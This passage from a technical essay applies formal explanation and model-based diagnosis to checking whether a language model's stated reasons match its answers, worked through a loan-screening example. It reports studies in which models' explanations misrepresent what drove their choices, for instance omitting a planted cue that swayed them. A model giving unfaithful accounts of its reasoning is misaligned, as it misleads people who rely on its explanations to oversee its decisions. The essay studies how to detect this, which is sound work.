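- A set X of features guarantees the prediction if κ(x) = c for *every* input x that agrees with v on all the features in X.
- A set Y of features can alter the prediction if κ(x) ≠ c for *some* input x that agrees with v on all the features outside Y.

Abductive explanations are the minimal sets X, and contrastive explanations are the minimal sets Y. One edited input is enough to show that changing Y can alter the prediction, but we need a proof that covers every input to show that X guarantees the prediction.

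*On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues, 2020) proved that the abductive explanations are the minimal hitting sets of the contrastive ones, and vice versa. In the example, a set that hits both {1} and {2, 3} must contain 1 and either 2 or 3, so the minimal hitting sets are {1, 2} and {1, 3}. A set that hits both of those must contain either 1 or both 2 and 3, which gives {1} and {2, 3} again.

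The proof relies on Reiter's theorem, and the result holds for much the same reason. If a set of features shares none with some contrastive explanation, all the features in that explanation are free to change, so the set cannot guarantee the prediction.

Their result also implies that a feature belongs to some abductive explanation exactly when it belongs to some contrastive one. All three features of the loan application are relevant in this sense, although none makes a difference alone.

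Changing the features listed in a contrastive explanation does not always change the prediction. If the bank's form recorded income as an amount, a small raise might leave the applicant below the limit. In *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations*, Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva (2026) therefore define a stronger kind of explanation. It specifies the new values and any old values that must stay, and it guarantees a different prediction whatever values the remaining features have. They computed such explanations for neural networks and for classifiers built from many decision trees.

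### Explanation as diagnosis

Marques-Silva shows how to turn the search for explanations into a diagnosis problem. Each feature serves as a component, and "working" means the feature keeps its original value.

- The system description contains, for each feature i, the statement "xᵢ = vᵢ or AB(i)". If feature i is not abnormal, it has the value it had in the input.
- The observation is κ(x) ≠ c, which says that the classifier gave a different class.

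We suppose that the classifier gave a different class from the one observed, and ask which assumptions contradict this. For the loan application, we suppose that the bank accepted. That contradicts the assumption that feature 1 kept its value, so {1} is a conflict. It also contradicts the assumptions about features 2 and 3 taken together, so {2, 3} is another. To remove both contradictions, we must withdraw the assumption about feature 1 and one of the other two, so the minimal diagnoses are {1, 2} and {1, 3}. A minimal conflict is therefore an abductive explanation, and a minimal diagnosis is a contrastive explanation.

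The terms are confusing because an abductive explanation corresponds to a conflict, not to an abductive diagnosis. Abductive explanations and abductive diagnoses are similar in that both must logically imply the result they account for.

Marques-Silva admits that the reduction is "somewhat artificial". It also takes the classifier's known rules as given, and the only assumptions we can withdraw are that the input keeps its values, so it doesn't test anyone's explanation of the classifier. To test a model's stated reasons, we would have to include them among the assumptions.

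### Checking and repairing an explanation

The usual way to find an abductive explanation is to start with every feature fixed and try to free them one by one. At each step, an automated reasoner looks for an input that agrees with the original on the features still fixed but gets a different class. If it finds one, the feature goes back into the explanation; otherwise, the feature stays free.

In the loan example, suppose the program tries the features in the order 1, 2, 3. It can free feature 1, because low income and large debts still guarantee rejection. It cannot then free 2 or 3, so it returns {2, 3}. If it tries them in the order 3, 2, 1, it returns {1}. Both answers are right, and a user who sees only one might wrongly think it is the only one.

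The same procedure can check an explanation from another source. If someone explains the rejection by low income alone, the reasoner finds a counterexample, an applicant with a low income, no bankruptcy and no large debts whom the bank accepts, so the explanation is insufficient. To repair it while keeping as much of it as possible, the program can fix all the features again and first try to free those not in the explanation. It frees bankruptcy (feature 1) but cannot free large debts (feature 3) or low income (feature 2), so it returns {2, 3}. An explanation that includes both bankruptcy and low income is sufficient, but low income is superfluous, so the program removes it.

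Checks like these have exposed many insufficient explanations. Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, examined two methods, Anchors and SIS, that use sampling to pick a set of features meant to be enough for the prediction. They tested 100 images from each of three standard collections. The share of explanations that really were sufficient was:

| Method | Handwritten digits (MNIST) | Everyday objects (CIFAR-10) | Traffic signs (GTSRB) |
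|---|---|---|---|
| Anchors | 25% | 3% | 17% |
| SIS | 22% | 0% | 6% |

A single counterexample was enough to fail an explanation, which is a strict standard for methods that aim only to find nearly sufficient features. Still, a user who took their output as a guarantee would usually have been wrong.

A formal explanation can also differ from an accurate record of what a classifier did. Marques-Silva describes a decision tree for tic-tac-toe positions that tests five squares on the way to one prediction. The only abductive explanation contains two of them, because those two guarantee the prediction whatever the other three contain. A list of all five would still accurately describe the tree's steps. Abductive explanations describe only how the output depends on the input, so two classifiers that always give the same output have the same explanations, even if they compute it differently. An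 abductive explanation can therefore support a claim that certain factors were enough for the answer, but not that certain steps led to it.

### How large a network the method can handle

To check whether some features guarantee a neural network's prediction, a program must reason about all the inputs that share those features. This problem is NP-complete, so in the worst case the work required by every known method grows exponentially with the size of the network. Finding a minimal explanation takes about one such check per feature, and since every pixel is a feature, an image needs about as many checks as it has pixels.

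*From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) put the limit at networks with a few tens of units. It proposed considering only inputs within a set distance of the original, so that programs built to find small, misleading changes to an input could do the checking. The duality between the two kinds of explanation still holds under this restriction, but the guarantee covers only inputs within that distance. In the paper's example of a classifier with three numerical features, fixing one feature is enough if the others can change only slightly, but all three must be fixed if features can take any value.

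With that restriction, researchers can now explain image classifiers. Bassan and colleagues merge neurons that behave alike, which gives a smaller network whose output is a range that always contains the original network's output. Whatever is sufficient for the smaller network is therefore sufficient for the original. If the smaller network is too coarse to settle a question, the program splits some of the merged neurons and tries again. Merging cut the average time per image from about 3.5 minutes to 2 minutes for digits, from 31 minutes to 20 minutes for everyday objects, and from 6.5 hours to almost 3 hours for traffic signs.

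Freeing many pixels at once would be faster, but it can be unsafe. In the loan example, each of the three features is safe to free alone, but freeing 1 and 2 together lets the decision change. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) calls such features "individually irrelevant yet jointly critical". Its program calculates an upper limit on the combined effect of a batch of pixels, and frees the batch only if that effect cannot overturn the prediction.

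For one traffic-sign network, this took 7.4 seconds and left 322 pixels in the explanation, compared with 185 seconds and 338 pixels for the leading exact method. Because the limit is cautious, the explanation is certain to be sufficient but may include unnecessary pixels. Using an exact solver to settle which pixels were necessary raised the time to 138 seconds. Boumazouza and colleagues also produced the first formal explanations for ResNet-2B, a deeper network trained on CIFAR-10, but they had to use approximation because exact methods could not handle the network.

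Exact computation now works for small image classifiers when each pixel can change only slightly. The explanations often include hundreds of pixels, which makes them hard for a person to understand.

### Why it does not reach large language models

Formal explainability needs a logical encoding of the whole model. Ignatiev and colleagues argued in 2020 that first-order logic can represent any existing machine-learning model, so the obstacle is size. Exact methods already fail on ResNet-2B, which is much smaller than a large language model with billions of parameters. Outsiders also often can't obtain those parameters.

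The method also needs a fixed set of features, each with known possible values, which a loan form has but a prompt lacks. We could treat each token as a feature, but most replacements would turn the text into nonsense, and inserting a sentence would shift every token after it. We could instead list facts, such as a patient's age and symptoms, but someone must then decide which facts to list and what may replace them. The explanation depends on which changes we allow, as the example from Huang and Marques-Silva shows.

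A language model also runs once for every token it writes, whereas a classifier gives its class in one pass. In *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems*, Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2023) studied networks that make a series of decisions, for instance to steer a robot. Explaining k decisions directly means encoding a network k times as large, which can make checking time grow exponentially. The team found ways to avoid encoding every step at once, but their tasks were far smaller than writing a paragraph.

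Part of the logic carries over without any encoding. If an edit to features 1 and 2 makes the bank accept, then feature 3 alone was not enough for a rejection, and every sufficient explanation must include 1 or 2. An experimenter can draw this conclusion from just the edited input and the new answer, as long as the answer did not change by chance. But we lose the guarantee that comes with an abductive explanation, because no finite number of experiments covers every possible prompt.

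### One diagnosis for several failed tests

If we replace proofs with experiments, we will have many results, and one account of the model must fit them all. Programmers face this problem when a faulty program fails several tests. *Model-Based Diagnosis with Multiple Observations* (Orvalho, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2025) presents CFaults, a tool that diagnoses C programs and circuits. For a program, the components are its statements, and each observation is a failed test, with its input and expected output.

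Their example is a short program that should print the largest of three numbers. Line 5 contains the condition for printing the first number, line 8 the condition for the second and line 11 the condition for the third. All three conditions are wrong. If we trust the statements that read the input and print the output, each failed test incriminates different lines:

| Input | Correct output | Actual output | Conditions at fault |
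|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 3 | nothing | line 11 |
| 6, 2, 1 | 6 | 1 | lines 5 and 11 |
| −1, 3, 1 | 3 | nothing | line 8 |

No single test reveals all three faults. The only set of conditions that accounts for every failure is {5, 8, 11}.

Older tools diagnose each test separately and then combine the results, which can go wrong. BugAssist ranks diagnoses by how many tests they appear in. It chose lines 4 and 13, a pair that appeared in every test but includes none of the wrong conditions. Line 4 reads the input, and if we treat it as faulty, the variables can take whatever values give the right output. SNIPER combines one diagnosis from each test in every possible way. It found {5, 8, 11}, along with 1,296 other sets.

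CFaults makes one copy of the program for each failed test and joins the copies into a single logical formula. The copies share their assumptions about which statements are sound, so a statement suspected in one test is suspected in all of them. A suspected condition may still be true in one test and false in another, just as a faulty adder may produce any sum. A solver then searches for the set of statements with the lowest total weight that could be treated as faulty. Statements that read input or print output have a high weight, so the solver favours faults in the program's logic.

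Orvalho and colleagues compared the tools on 682 faulty student programs, with a limit of one hour per program. CFaults found a valid diagnosis for 480 programs, HSD for 375, BugAssist for 265 and SNIPER for 234. HSD checks each proposed diagnosis against the tests one at a time and builds hitting sets from the conflicts it finds. On more than 12,000 faulty circuits, HSD did better than CFaults, succeeding on 80% compared with 74%. The single joint formula that CFaults uses is therefore not always the quickest way to find a diagnosis that fits every test.

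## How can a model's stated reasons be written as assumptions to be diagnosed?

De Kleer and Williams distinguished repairing a faulty device from revising a faulty description of a device. Testing a model's explanation of itself is the second task, so if the explanation doesn't match the model's answers, the explanation has to change.

Some researchers instead change the answers to fit the explanations. Luo, Nahian and colleagues (2026), in *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time*, use a second language model to find and delete the facts in a question that the explanation doesn't give as reasons. The original model then answers the shortened question, so the deleted facts can't affect its new answer. This may be a good way to make hiring decisions, but it repairs the device and leaves open whether the first explanation was true. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026),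 in *Position*, describe two possible aims for training, shifting a model's descriptions of itself towards its behaviour or the reverse, but to test an explanation we have to leave the model as it is.

The translation from circuits to explanations is a construction and not an established method.

### What takes the place of the circuit

Suppose a language model screens loan applications. It rejects one and explains that the applicant's low income was the reason and that the postcode played no part. We can call the first claim R (reason) and the second N (no part).

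| In a circuit | In an explanation |
|---|---|
| Assumption: multiplier M1 works | Assumption: claim R is true |
| System description: the wiring, and what each part computes | System description: what each claim predicts about edited applications |
| Observation: the meter at F shows 10 | Observation: the model rejects an edited application |
| Diagnosis: parts that may be faulty | Diagnosis: claims that may be false |

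The system description now consists of rules such as "if R is true and someone raises the income to £60,000, the model approves". In Reiter's notation, AB(R) means that R is false, and the rule applies only if ¬AB(R) holds. Reiter also used such rules outside circuits, for example to say that a normal adult heart beats 70 to 90 times a minute. His definitions need only a list of assumptions that might be wrong and a way to tell when they contradict the observations.

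*A Theory of Interactive Debugging of Knowledge Bases in Monotonic Logics* (2016) is a precedent for diagnosing statements instead of parts. It treats the formulas in a knowledge base, a collection of logical statements, as the components. In one example, the diagnoses are {1}, {2} and {5, 7}, so the mistake could be formula 1 alone, formula 2 alone, or formulas 5 and 7 together.

R and N are claims about behaviour. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) likewise treats the explanations it tests as claims about behaviour that counterfactual experiments can check, not as descriptions of the model's internal computation.

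### Splitting an explanation into claims

A single sentence often contains more than one claim. Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, asked models to choose between candidates with short profiles and to name what was missing from one they had ruled out. One model's stated reason for ruling out the film *The Hole in the Wall* was that its profile did not mention the director's death. This claims both that the profile lacks that fact and that the gap is why the model ruled the film out. The first claim can be checked by reading the profile, but the second takes an experiment. The first is still worth checking, since about 32% of the specific complaints named something that was in the profile.

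The claims should be separate enough that one can be false while the others are true. De Kleer and Williams point out that the list of things that can go wrong sets the "grain size" of a diagnosis. If "low income and a short employment history were the reasons" counts as one assumption, no diagnosis can show which half to drop. Splitting it in two allows a more precise diagnosis but usually requires more experiments.

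*Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis* (Kamalov, 2026) applies this sorting to 51,200 reports, in which language models explained the forecasts of a separate model that predicts dementia from scans and other tests. A program split each report into small claims and labelled them by type, which determined how to check them. Some claims stated whether a missing test result would change the forecast. Kamalov had withheld results that were available, so the check was to put them back, run the forecast again and see whether it moved by more than a set amount. Only 27% to 41% of these claims were right before Kamalov added a step to check and correct them. The language models were explaining another model rather than themselves, but the claims came with definite predictions.

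Finding the right prediction for R takes some care, because "low income was the reason" could mean two things:

- The model would have approved the same application with a higher income.
- The low income was enough for a rejection, whatever else the application contained.

An experimenter tests the first reading by raising the income and leaving everything else unchanged, and the second by keeping the income low and changing other things. The second reading can be true when the first is false, as in the earlier example of the bank's classifier, which rejected an applicant on two separate grounds. From here on, R has the first meaning.

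R must also specify an income that would no longer count as low. If the applicant earns £18,000 and a raise to £20,000 doesn't help, someone could defend R by saying that £20,000 is still low. The experimenter should therefore choose an amount before running the test, or ask the model to name one. This example uses £60,000.

### Reasons that predict nothing

Suppose the model had instead written that it "weighed the applicant's circumstances as a whole". This statement could be true whatever the model does with an edited application, so the system description has no rule for it. It is therefore never needed to derive a contradiction, and never appears in a minimal conflict or a diagnosis.

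Without a contradiction, the only diagnosis is that nothing is wrong. This is sensible for a circuit, where every part has a known function, but it means that a model could pass every test of its explanations by never making a definite claim. Pres and colleagues see a similar danger in training models to be consistent, because a model may learn to avoid contradiction trivially by being very cautious.

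Vague reasons also do little to help readers. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) asked people to predict a model's answer to a follow-up question and to describe their thinking. The explanations helped most when they stated an explicit criterion that people could apply to the new question. When an explanation did not address the condition that had changed, readers had no stable rule to apply. A diagnostician should therefore list claims that yield no predictions as untested rather than true.

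### Assumptions about the test

The prediction that the model will approve an edited application depends on R and on at least three auxiliary assumptions, which concern the test rather than the explanation. Each of these three has turned out to be false in a published experiment.

- *The experimenter read the claim correctly.* Some of Kamalov's reports stated in which direction a piece of evidence had pushed the forecast. His rule-based checker missed most of the errors in these statements.
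- *The edit changed only what it was meant to change.* Luo and colleagues used a language model to edit questions about two people, and it often mixed up which answer option referred to which person. They relabelled the people "Person 1" and "Person 2", which made their measurements more valid.
- *The scoring was correct.* Rastogi's program for reading the models' choices returned the option that the model had just rejected in 17.1% of the responses in which the true choice was clear. Without a correction, six comparisons would have seemed statistically significant instead of four.

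Rastogi tested the stated reasons by adding the missing fact to the rejected candidate's profile and asking again. When the profile of *The Hole in the Wall* gained a sentence about the director's death, the model switched to that film and gave the new sentence as its reason. An edit can have unintended effects even when made without error, but adding an irrelevant sentence of about the same length in the same place made no difference. The stated reason did seem to matter in this case.

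The overall results were weaker. In one of three designs, cases in which the missing fact made the model switch and the irrelevant sentence didn't were about 3.6 times as common as the reverse. The other two designs did not confirm this. The strongest result was that the irrelevant sentence alone made the model switch to the edited candidate more often when the model had named that candidate as ruled out than when it had never mentioned it. So extra text can change a choice because of where it appears, and an experimenter who didn't use irrelevant text as a control might attribute that effect to the stated reason.

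A further assumption is that the model would give the same answer again if nothing changed. Rastogi set the models to always pick the most probable token, and all 1,264 repeats without an edit gave the original choice. Models in ordinary use are less stable, so a single changed answer may be due to chance. The loan example ignores this problem for now.

### Why a failed prediction does not single out one claim

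An experiment tests several assumptions at once. In the early twentieth century, the physicist Pierre Duhem argued in *Physical Theory and Experiment* that a failed prediction shows that at least one of the hypotheses behind it is wrong, but not which.

One of his examples concerns polarized light, whose waves vibrate in a single direction. F. E. Neumann had assumed that the vibration is parallel to what physicists call the plane of polarization. O. Wiener worked out that, if so, two crossing beams should produce light and dark bands. He found no such bands and concluded that Neumann was wrong. But Wiener had also assumed that brightness depends on the average kinetic energy of the vibration, and Henri Poincaré showed that Neumann's hypothesis survives without that assumption. In diagnostic terms, Wiener had found a conflict that contained Neumann's hypothesis and several assumptions about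 light and its measurement.

Duhem compares the physicist to a doctor, who has to work out what is wrong from symptoms that affect the whole body, rather than to a watchmaker, who can take the watch apart and examine each wheel. Someone who tests a model's explanation by editing prompts is in the doctor's position, because each claim yields a prediction only when combined with assumptions about the test.

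The philosopher W. V. O. Quine extended Duhem's argument from physics to all knowledge. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory*, Quine held that we can keep any belief if we change enough others, but that in practice we prefer to make as few changes as possible and to spare our most central beliefs. That preference is not always a good guide. When Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's theory predicted, astronomers kept the theory and proposed an unknown planet, which led to the discovery of Neptune. When Mercury also strayed from its predicted orbit, they proposed another planet, Vulcan, but it did not exist, and explaining Mercury's orbit required Einstein's general relativity.

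Dietrich and Honenberger (2020), in *Duhem's problem revisited*, conclude that proposed solutions to Duhem's problem all use extra information about the system under test. Logic alone doesn't show which assumption is wrong. Model-based diagnosis has the same limit, but it records which assumptions each failed prediction relied on. When several predictions fail, the overlaps between these sets of assumptions can rule out some of the possible errors.

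### Working through the loan example

Suppose a program edits the loan applications automatically. Let E be the assumption that this editor makes clean edits. To keep the example small, we take it as given that the experimenter read the claims correctly, that the scoring is right and that the model's answers are stable. The two experiments turn out as follows:

| Edit | Prediction | Assumptions behind it | Model's answer |
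|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the income to £60,000 | approve | R and E | reject |
| Change the postcode | reject | N and E | approve |

Both predictions fail, so the conflicts are {R, E} and {N, E}. E belongs to both, so withdrawing E alone removes both contradictions. If we keep E, we have to withdraw R to deal with the income result and N to deal with the postcode result. The minimal diagnoses are therefore {E}, in which the editor is at fault, and {R, N}, in which the explanation is wrong about both income and postcode.

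Three assumptions give eight candidates, and these results rule out three: that nothing is wrong, that only R is wrong, and that only N is wrong. R and N could still both be true if the edits were not clean. The editor might have raised the income figure but left in a sentence about how hard it is to live on £18,000 a year. When it changed the postcode, it might also have dropped a line about a missed loan payment. An experimenter who assumed the edits were clean would have concluded {R, N} and reported that both claims were false.

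Quine's preference for few changes would favour {E}, which has only one member, but both are diagnoses under Reiter's definition. Their relative probability depends on how often the editor makes mistakes and how often such explanations are false. A further experiment may distinguish between them.

The result also depends on whether E is one assumption or two. If E₁ means that the income edit was clean and E₂ that the postcode edit was clean, the conflicts are {R, E₁} and {N, E₂}, and there are four minimal diagnoses:

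- {R, N}: both claims are false.
- {R, E₂}: the income claim is false, and the postcode edit went wrong.
- {N, E₁}: the postcode claim is false, and the income edit went wrong.
- {E₁, E₂}: both edits went wrong.

The minimal diagnoses now include the possibility that just one claim in the explanation is false. With a single E, this possibility was still a candidate, for instance {R, E}, but it wasn't minimal because {E} was also a candidate. A single assumption is appropriate if one bug in the editor would probably spoil both edits, while separate assumptions are better if the editor makes occasional, unrelated errors.

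If the experimenter also doubts the scoring, they add another assumption, S, to both of the original conflicts, and {S} becomes a third minimal diagnosis. In general, a false auxiliary assumption could explain every failure if every test relies on it. Only a test that doesn't use the editor, such as one on an application edited by hand, could rule out {E}.

### When the explanation leaves something out

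Now suppose the model had mentioned only the low income. The postcode edit still turns the rejection into an approval, but this does not contradict the explanation. R could be true, since the model might have approved the applicant with either a higher income or a different postcode.

To get a conflict, we need the completeness assumption, K, that the explanation names every factor that mattered. The explanation does not name the postcode, so K predicts that changing the postcode will make no difference. With the same two results as before, the conflicts are {R, E} and {K, E}, and the minimal diagnoses are {E} and {R, K}. K plays the same logical role as N, but whereas a false N means the model made a false statement about the postcode, a false K means the explanation is incomplete, and the mistake may lie with a reader who took it to be complete.

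Luo and colleagues build this assumption into their definitions. They divide the facts in a question into those the explanation credits and those it doesn't, and treat the uncredited ones as facts that the explanation implies are irrelevant. An explanation is complete if none of the uncredited facts affected the answer, and sound if all of the credited ones did. In the loan example, R bears on soundness and K on completeness. (Barez and colleagues used "soundness" for valid reasoning, which is a different matter.)

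The completeness assumption, K, can make a large difference to the verdict. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) added a planted cue to multiple-choice questions, such as a sentence in which an expert endorsed a wrong option. This made models choose that option 64 to 68 percentage points more often. When asked to explain their answers, three of the four models attributed the answer to the cue in at most 1.8% of cases, and the fourth did so in 6.4%. Many of these explanations conflict with the experiment if we assume K. Without K, an explanation can omit the cue without contradicting anything, and only what the model did write can be false.

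Taken literally, K is almost certain to be false, because even a comma can change a model's answer. Before the test, the experimenter therefore needs to list the factors that K covers. Luo and colleagues accept a similar limit, since their method guarantees completeness only for the facts that the second model has identified. It also helps to decide how large an effect must be to count, as Kamalov did for the dementia forecasts. A separate completeness assumption for each listed factor is better than a general K, because once the postcode has refuted a general K, we can't use it to find out whether the explanation also left out the applicant's age.

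### Steps of reasoning as components

The steps of an inference can also serve as components, so we can treat a chain of thought much like a circuit. Suppose the model writes that the applicant earns £1,500 a month and pays £900 in rent, that rent therefore takes 60% of the income, and that this is over the limit of 40%, so it rejects the application. This gives two claims about how the model reached its answer:

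- W: the model worked out the share from the income and the rent.
- D: the model decided by comparing that share with the limit.

The editor doubles the monthly income to £3,000, and the model generates new reasoning. The share should now be 30%, so the model should approve. This prediction relies on W, D and E. If the model still rejects, {W, D, E} is a conflict, and any one of the three could be false.

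The experimenter can return to the original application, replace "60%" with "30%" in the model's written reasoning by hand, and let the model continue from there. The prediction that the model will no longer reject the application relies on D and on a new auxiliary assumption, H, that the replacement had no side effects. It doesn't rely on W, because the experimenter supplied the share, or on E, because the automatic editor wasn't used. H could be false if the model notices that 30% doesn't match the figures in the application and works out the share again. If the model still rejects, {D, H} is a conflict too, and the minimal diagnoses are {D}, {W, H} and {E, H}. If we are confident in H, D must be false, so the comparison in the text did not decide the answer.

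An error in one step doesn't make the later steps false. If the model had miscalculated the share as 70% and then compared 70% with the limit, D would still be true, just as an adder works properly when it adds two wrong numbers. The interactive tool in *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) makes a similar distinction in long chains of thought, marking steps that contain errors separately from later steps "polluted" by them. It looks for mistakes in the reasoning, but not for differences between the written reasoning and what produced the answer.

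The same is true of the most developed attempt to diagnose reasoning steps. In *SymDiag*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026) translate each step into Prolog, a logic programming language, and check whether it follows from the steps before it. A step may fail because it was translated badly, so they make two independent translations and compare them. If these differ widely, or if the failure disappears after a harmless rewording, they attribute the failure to the translation. This is a practical way to handle the assumption that someone has read the claim correctly.

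Cui and colleagues call a chain of thought faithful if the final answer is right and the reasoning has no verifiable defect. By that definition, a valid calculation that the model never used would count as faithful, while an accurate report of the model's bad arithmetic would not. W and D are claims about what the model did, so checking the logic of the text can't show whether they are true.

### The nearest published work

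No published system appears to derive conflicts between a model's stated reasons and its answers, then compute which assumptions could be wrong, though several have some of the necessary parts.

Pres and colleagues propose ways to compare explanations with behaviour. In one, an experimenter changes a factor that the chain of thought called decisive and checks whether the reasoning accounts for the new answer. The score is 0 if it does and −1 if it doesn't. A score of −1 shows that something is wrong, but not which claim is wrong or whether the fault lies in the edit instead.

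*Global Consistency Repair for Natural-Language Claim Sets* (He, Kirschbaum and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) computes minimal conflicts and hitting sets using ordinary sentences as the components. Its program, QXR, takes claims from sources such as retrieved documents and uses a language model to check whether groups of them are consistent. QXR narrows each inconsistent group to a minimal conflict, deletes a small hitting set, and repeats the process until the model finds no more contradictions.

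Checking claims in pairs isn't enough to rule out a contradiction. Any two of "Anna is older than Ben", "Ben is older than Carl" and "Carl is older than Anna" are consistent, but all three can't be true. Explanations can have the same problem, for example if a model gives three reasons that are plausible in any pair but together imply contradictory decisions.

QXR compares claims only with one another, so a consistent but false explanation would pass. One might adapt it by adding the model's answers to edited prompts as facts that the program must not delete, along with the predictions and the auxiliary assumptions. The language model that judges consistency can make mistakes, so its reliability would be another auxiliary assumption.

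*When Are Aggregate Agent Traces Diagnosable?* (2026) applies hitting sets to records of AI agents' actions to find faulty components. In 12 test scenarios, an exact hitting-set program chose the same components as a simpler, greedy method, and both were exactly right in nine. The paper attributes this agreement to the experiments, which changed one component at a time and checked only for an effect tied to that component. Each resulting conflict therefore had only one member, which both methods had to choose.

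The same would happen in tests of explanations if each experiment checked one claim and the experimenter trusted everything else. In the loan example, if the experimenter assumed the edits were clean, the conflicts would be {R} and {N}, and the only minimal diagnosis would be {R, N}. Hitting sets become useful when failed predictions share an assumption that is open to doubt, as these two share E.

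## How would the next experiment be chosen when answers vary?

The loan example left two minimal diagnoses. In {E}, the automatic editor spoiled its edits. In {R, N}, the model's claims about income and postcode are both false. To choose an experiment that distinguishes them, we need a starting probability that each assumption is wrong. We will use invented probabilities of 0.3 for R, 0.2 for N and 0.1 for E, and treat the three as independent.

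### Three experiments and their costs

Five candidates remain after the two automatic edits. As with circuit parts, each candidate's starting probability is a product, such as 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.054 for {R, N}. The five products add up to 0.154, and dividing each product by this total gives that candidate's current probability.

| Candidate | Before the edits | Now |
|---|---|---|
| {E} | 0.056 | 0.364 |
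| {R, N} | 0.054 | 0.351 |
| {R, E} | 0.024 | 0.156 |
| {N, E} | 0.014 | 0.091 |
| {R, N, E} | 0.006 | 0.039 |

The chance that the editor is at fault has risen from 0.1 to about 0.65. The chance that at least one claim in the explanation is wrong has risen from 0.44 to about 0.64. These chances add up to more than 1 because the editor and the explanation can both be wrong.

The experimenter could now change the postcode by hand, raise the income by hand, or repeat one of the automatic edits. We assume that hand edits are clean and, for the moment, that the same application always gets the same answer. If someone changes the postcode by hand, the candidates predict the following:

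- *Reject*: {E} and {R, E}, with a total probability of 0.519. In both, N is true, so the postcode makes no difference.
- *Approve*: {R, N}, with 0.351. In this case the automatic edit was clean, so the hand edit produces the same application, which the model has already approved.
- *No prediction*: {N, E} and {R, N, E}, with 0.130.

Sharing the last 0.130 equally between the two answers gives 0.584 for a rejection and 0.416 for an approval. The entropy cost that de Kleer and Williams used for circuits (lower is better) is then:

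cost = 1 + 0.584 ln 0.584 + 0.416 ln 0.416 + 0.130 ln 2 = 1 − 0.314 − 0.365 + 0.090 = 0.41

The same calculation for the other experiments gives:

| Experiment | Chance of rejection | Chance of approval | No prediction | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change the postcode by hand | 0.584 | 0.416 | 0.130 | 0.41 |
| Raise the income by hand | 0.448 | 0.552 | 0.195 | 0.45 |
| Repeat the automatic income edit | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |

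With two possible answers, the score can't go below 0.31, so both hand edits are good experiments. Repeating an automatic edit gives no new information, because every candidate predicts the answer the model gave before.

Changing the postcode by hand is slightly better. If the model rejects, {R, N} is ruled out and all the remaining candidates contain E, so the editor must be at fault. The probability that R is false then returns to its initial value of 0.3, because a spoiled edit gives no evidence about the income claim.

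If the model approves, {E} and {R, E} are ruled out and N must be false. The chance that the editor is at fault drops to 0.16. The chance that R is false rises to 0.89, even though this experiment doesn't change the income. It rises because the hand edit gave the same result as the automatic one, which makes it more likely that the editor works, and if the editor works, the earlier income result is evidence against R.

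### Why the same prompt gets different answers

All of this relied on the model giving the same answer to the same application. In ordinary use, the network gives each possible next token i a score zᵢ, and a program picks one at random with probability proportional to exp(zᵢ/T). T is a setting called temperature, which controls how much the probabilities differ.

Suppose the model answers in one word and, at T = 1, chooses "reject" with probability 0.7. That probability rises to 0.84 at T = 0.5 and falls to 0.60 at T = 2. As T approaches 0, the probability approaches 1.

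Setting the temperature to 0 solved the problem in Rastogi's experiments, but *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) warns that the hardware can still cause differences, and that GPT-5 did not let users set the temperature. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) separates this unintended randomness from the deliberate randomness of sampling. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured the unintended kind on several types of processor. This randomness hardly affected tokens with probabilities near 0 or 1, but significantly affected those between 0.2 and 0.8, where a borderline loan decision would be.

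Lowering the temperature also changes what the experiment measures. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against lowering it just to reduce noise, because this alters the model's behaviour and can bias the result. When the answer is one word, an edit that cut the chance of rejection from 95% to 55% would show no effect at T = 0, but a cut from 51% to 49% would look like a complete reversal. If the bank runs its model at T = 1, the experimenter should test it at that temperature.

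### Likelihood in place of contradiction

When answers vary, a claim has to predict how often the model will give each answer. Suppose the model rejects the £60,000 application on 20% of runs if R is true and the edit is clean, and on 90% if R is false. A single rejection then doesn't contradict R, but it is 4.5 times as probable if R is false as it is if R is true and the edit is clean.

Now suppose the model rejects the application on four runs out of five. The probability of this result is:

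- if R is true: 5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 = 0.0064
- if R is false: 5 × 0.9⁴ × 0.1 = 0.328

The result is about 51 times as probable if R is false as if R is true. This likelihood ratio replaces the yes-or-no check for a contradiction.

The edit may still have been spoiled. Suppose a spoiled edit also leaves the rejection rate at 90%. With the same starting probabilities as before, the chance that R and E are both true starts at 0.63, falls to 0.27 after one rejection, and is 0.03 after the five runs. The conflict {R, E} now means that R and E are unlikely to both be true, though it remains possible.

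Repeating an automatic edit was useless when answers never varied, but now it helps show whether a surprising answer was a fluke. It doesn't show whether R or E is to blame, because both errors predict a 90% rejection rate. No matter how often the experimenter reruns the same edited application, the chance that the editor is at fault never rises above 0.27. *Bayesian Diagnosability and Active Fault Identification* (2025) states more generally that noisy measurements cannot reliably identify a fault if a false hypothesis makes the same predictions as the true one. Separating R from E still requires a different experiment, such as editing the application by hand.

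The ratio of 51 also depends on how precise the claim is. If R predicted only that the model would reject no more than half the time, a defender of R could choose a rate of 50%. Four rejections in five would then have a probability of 0.156, and the ratio would be only about 2 to 1. The experimenter therefore has to fix the predicted rates before running the test.

### How many runs are enough

Instead of fixing rates in advance, the experimenter could compare how often the model rejects the original and the edited application. The standard error, which indicates how far the measured difference is likely to be from the true one, is

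SE = √( p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ )

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rejection rates and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of runs. With 30 runs of each version and rates near 50%, this is √(0.25/30 + 0.25/30) = 0.129, or about 13 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends about twice as far in each direction. If the model rejects the original 18 times out of 30 and the edited version 14 times, the difference of 13 points could easily be chance.

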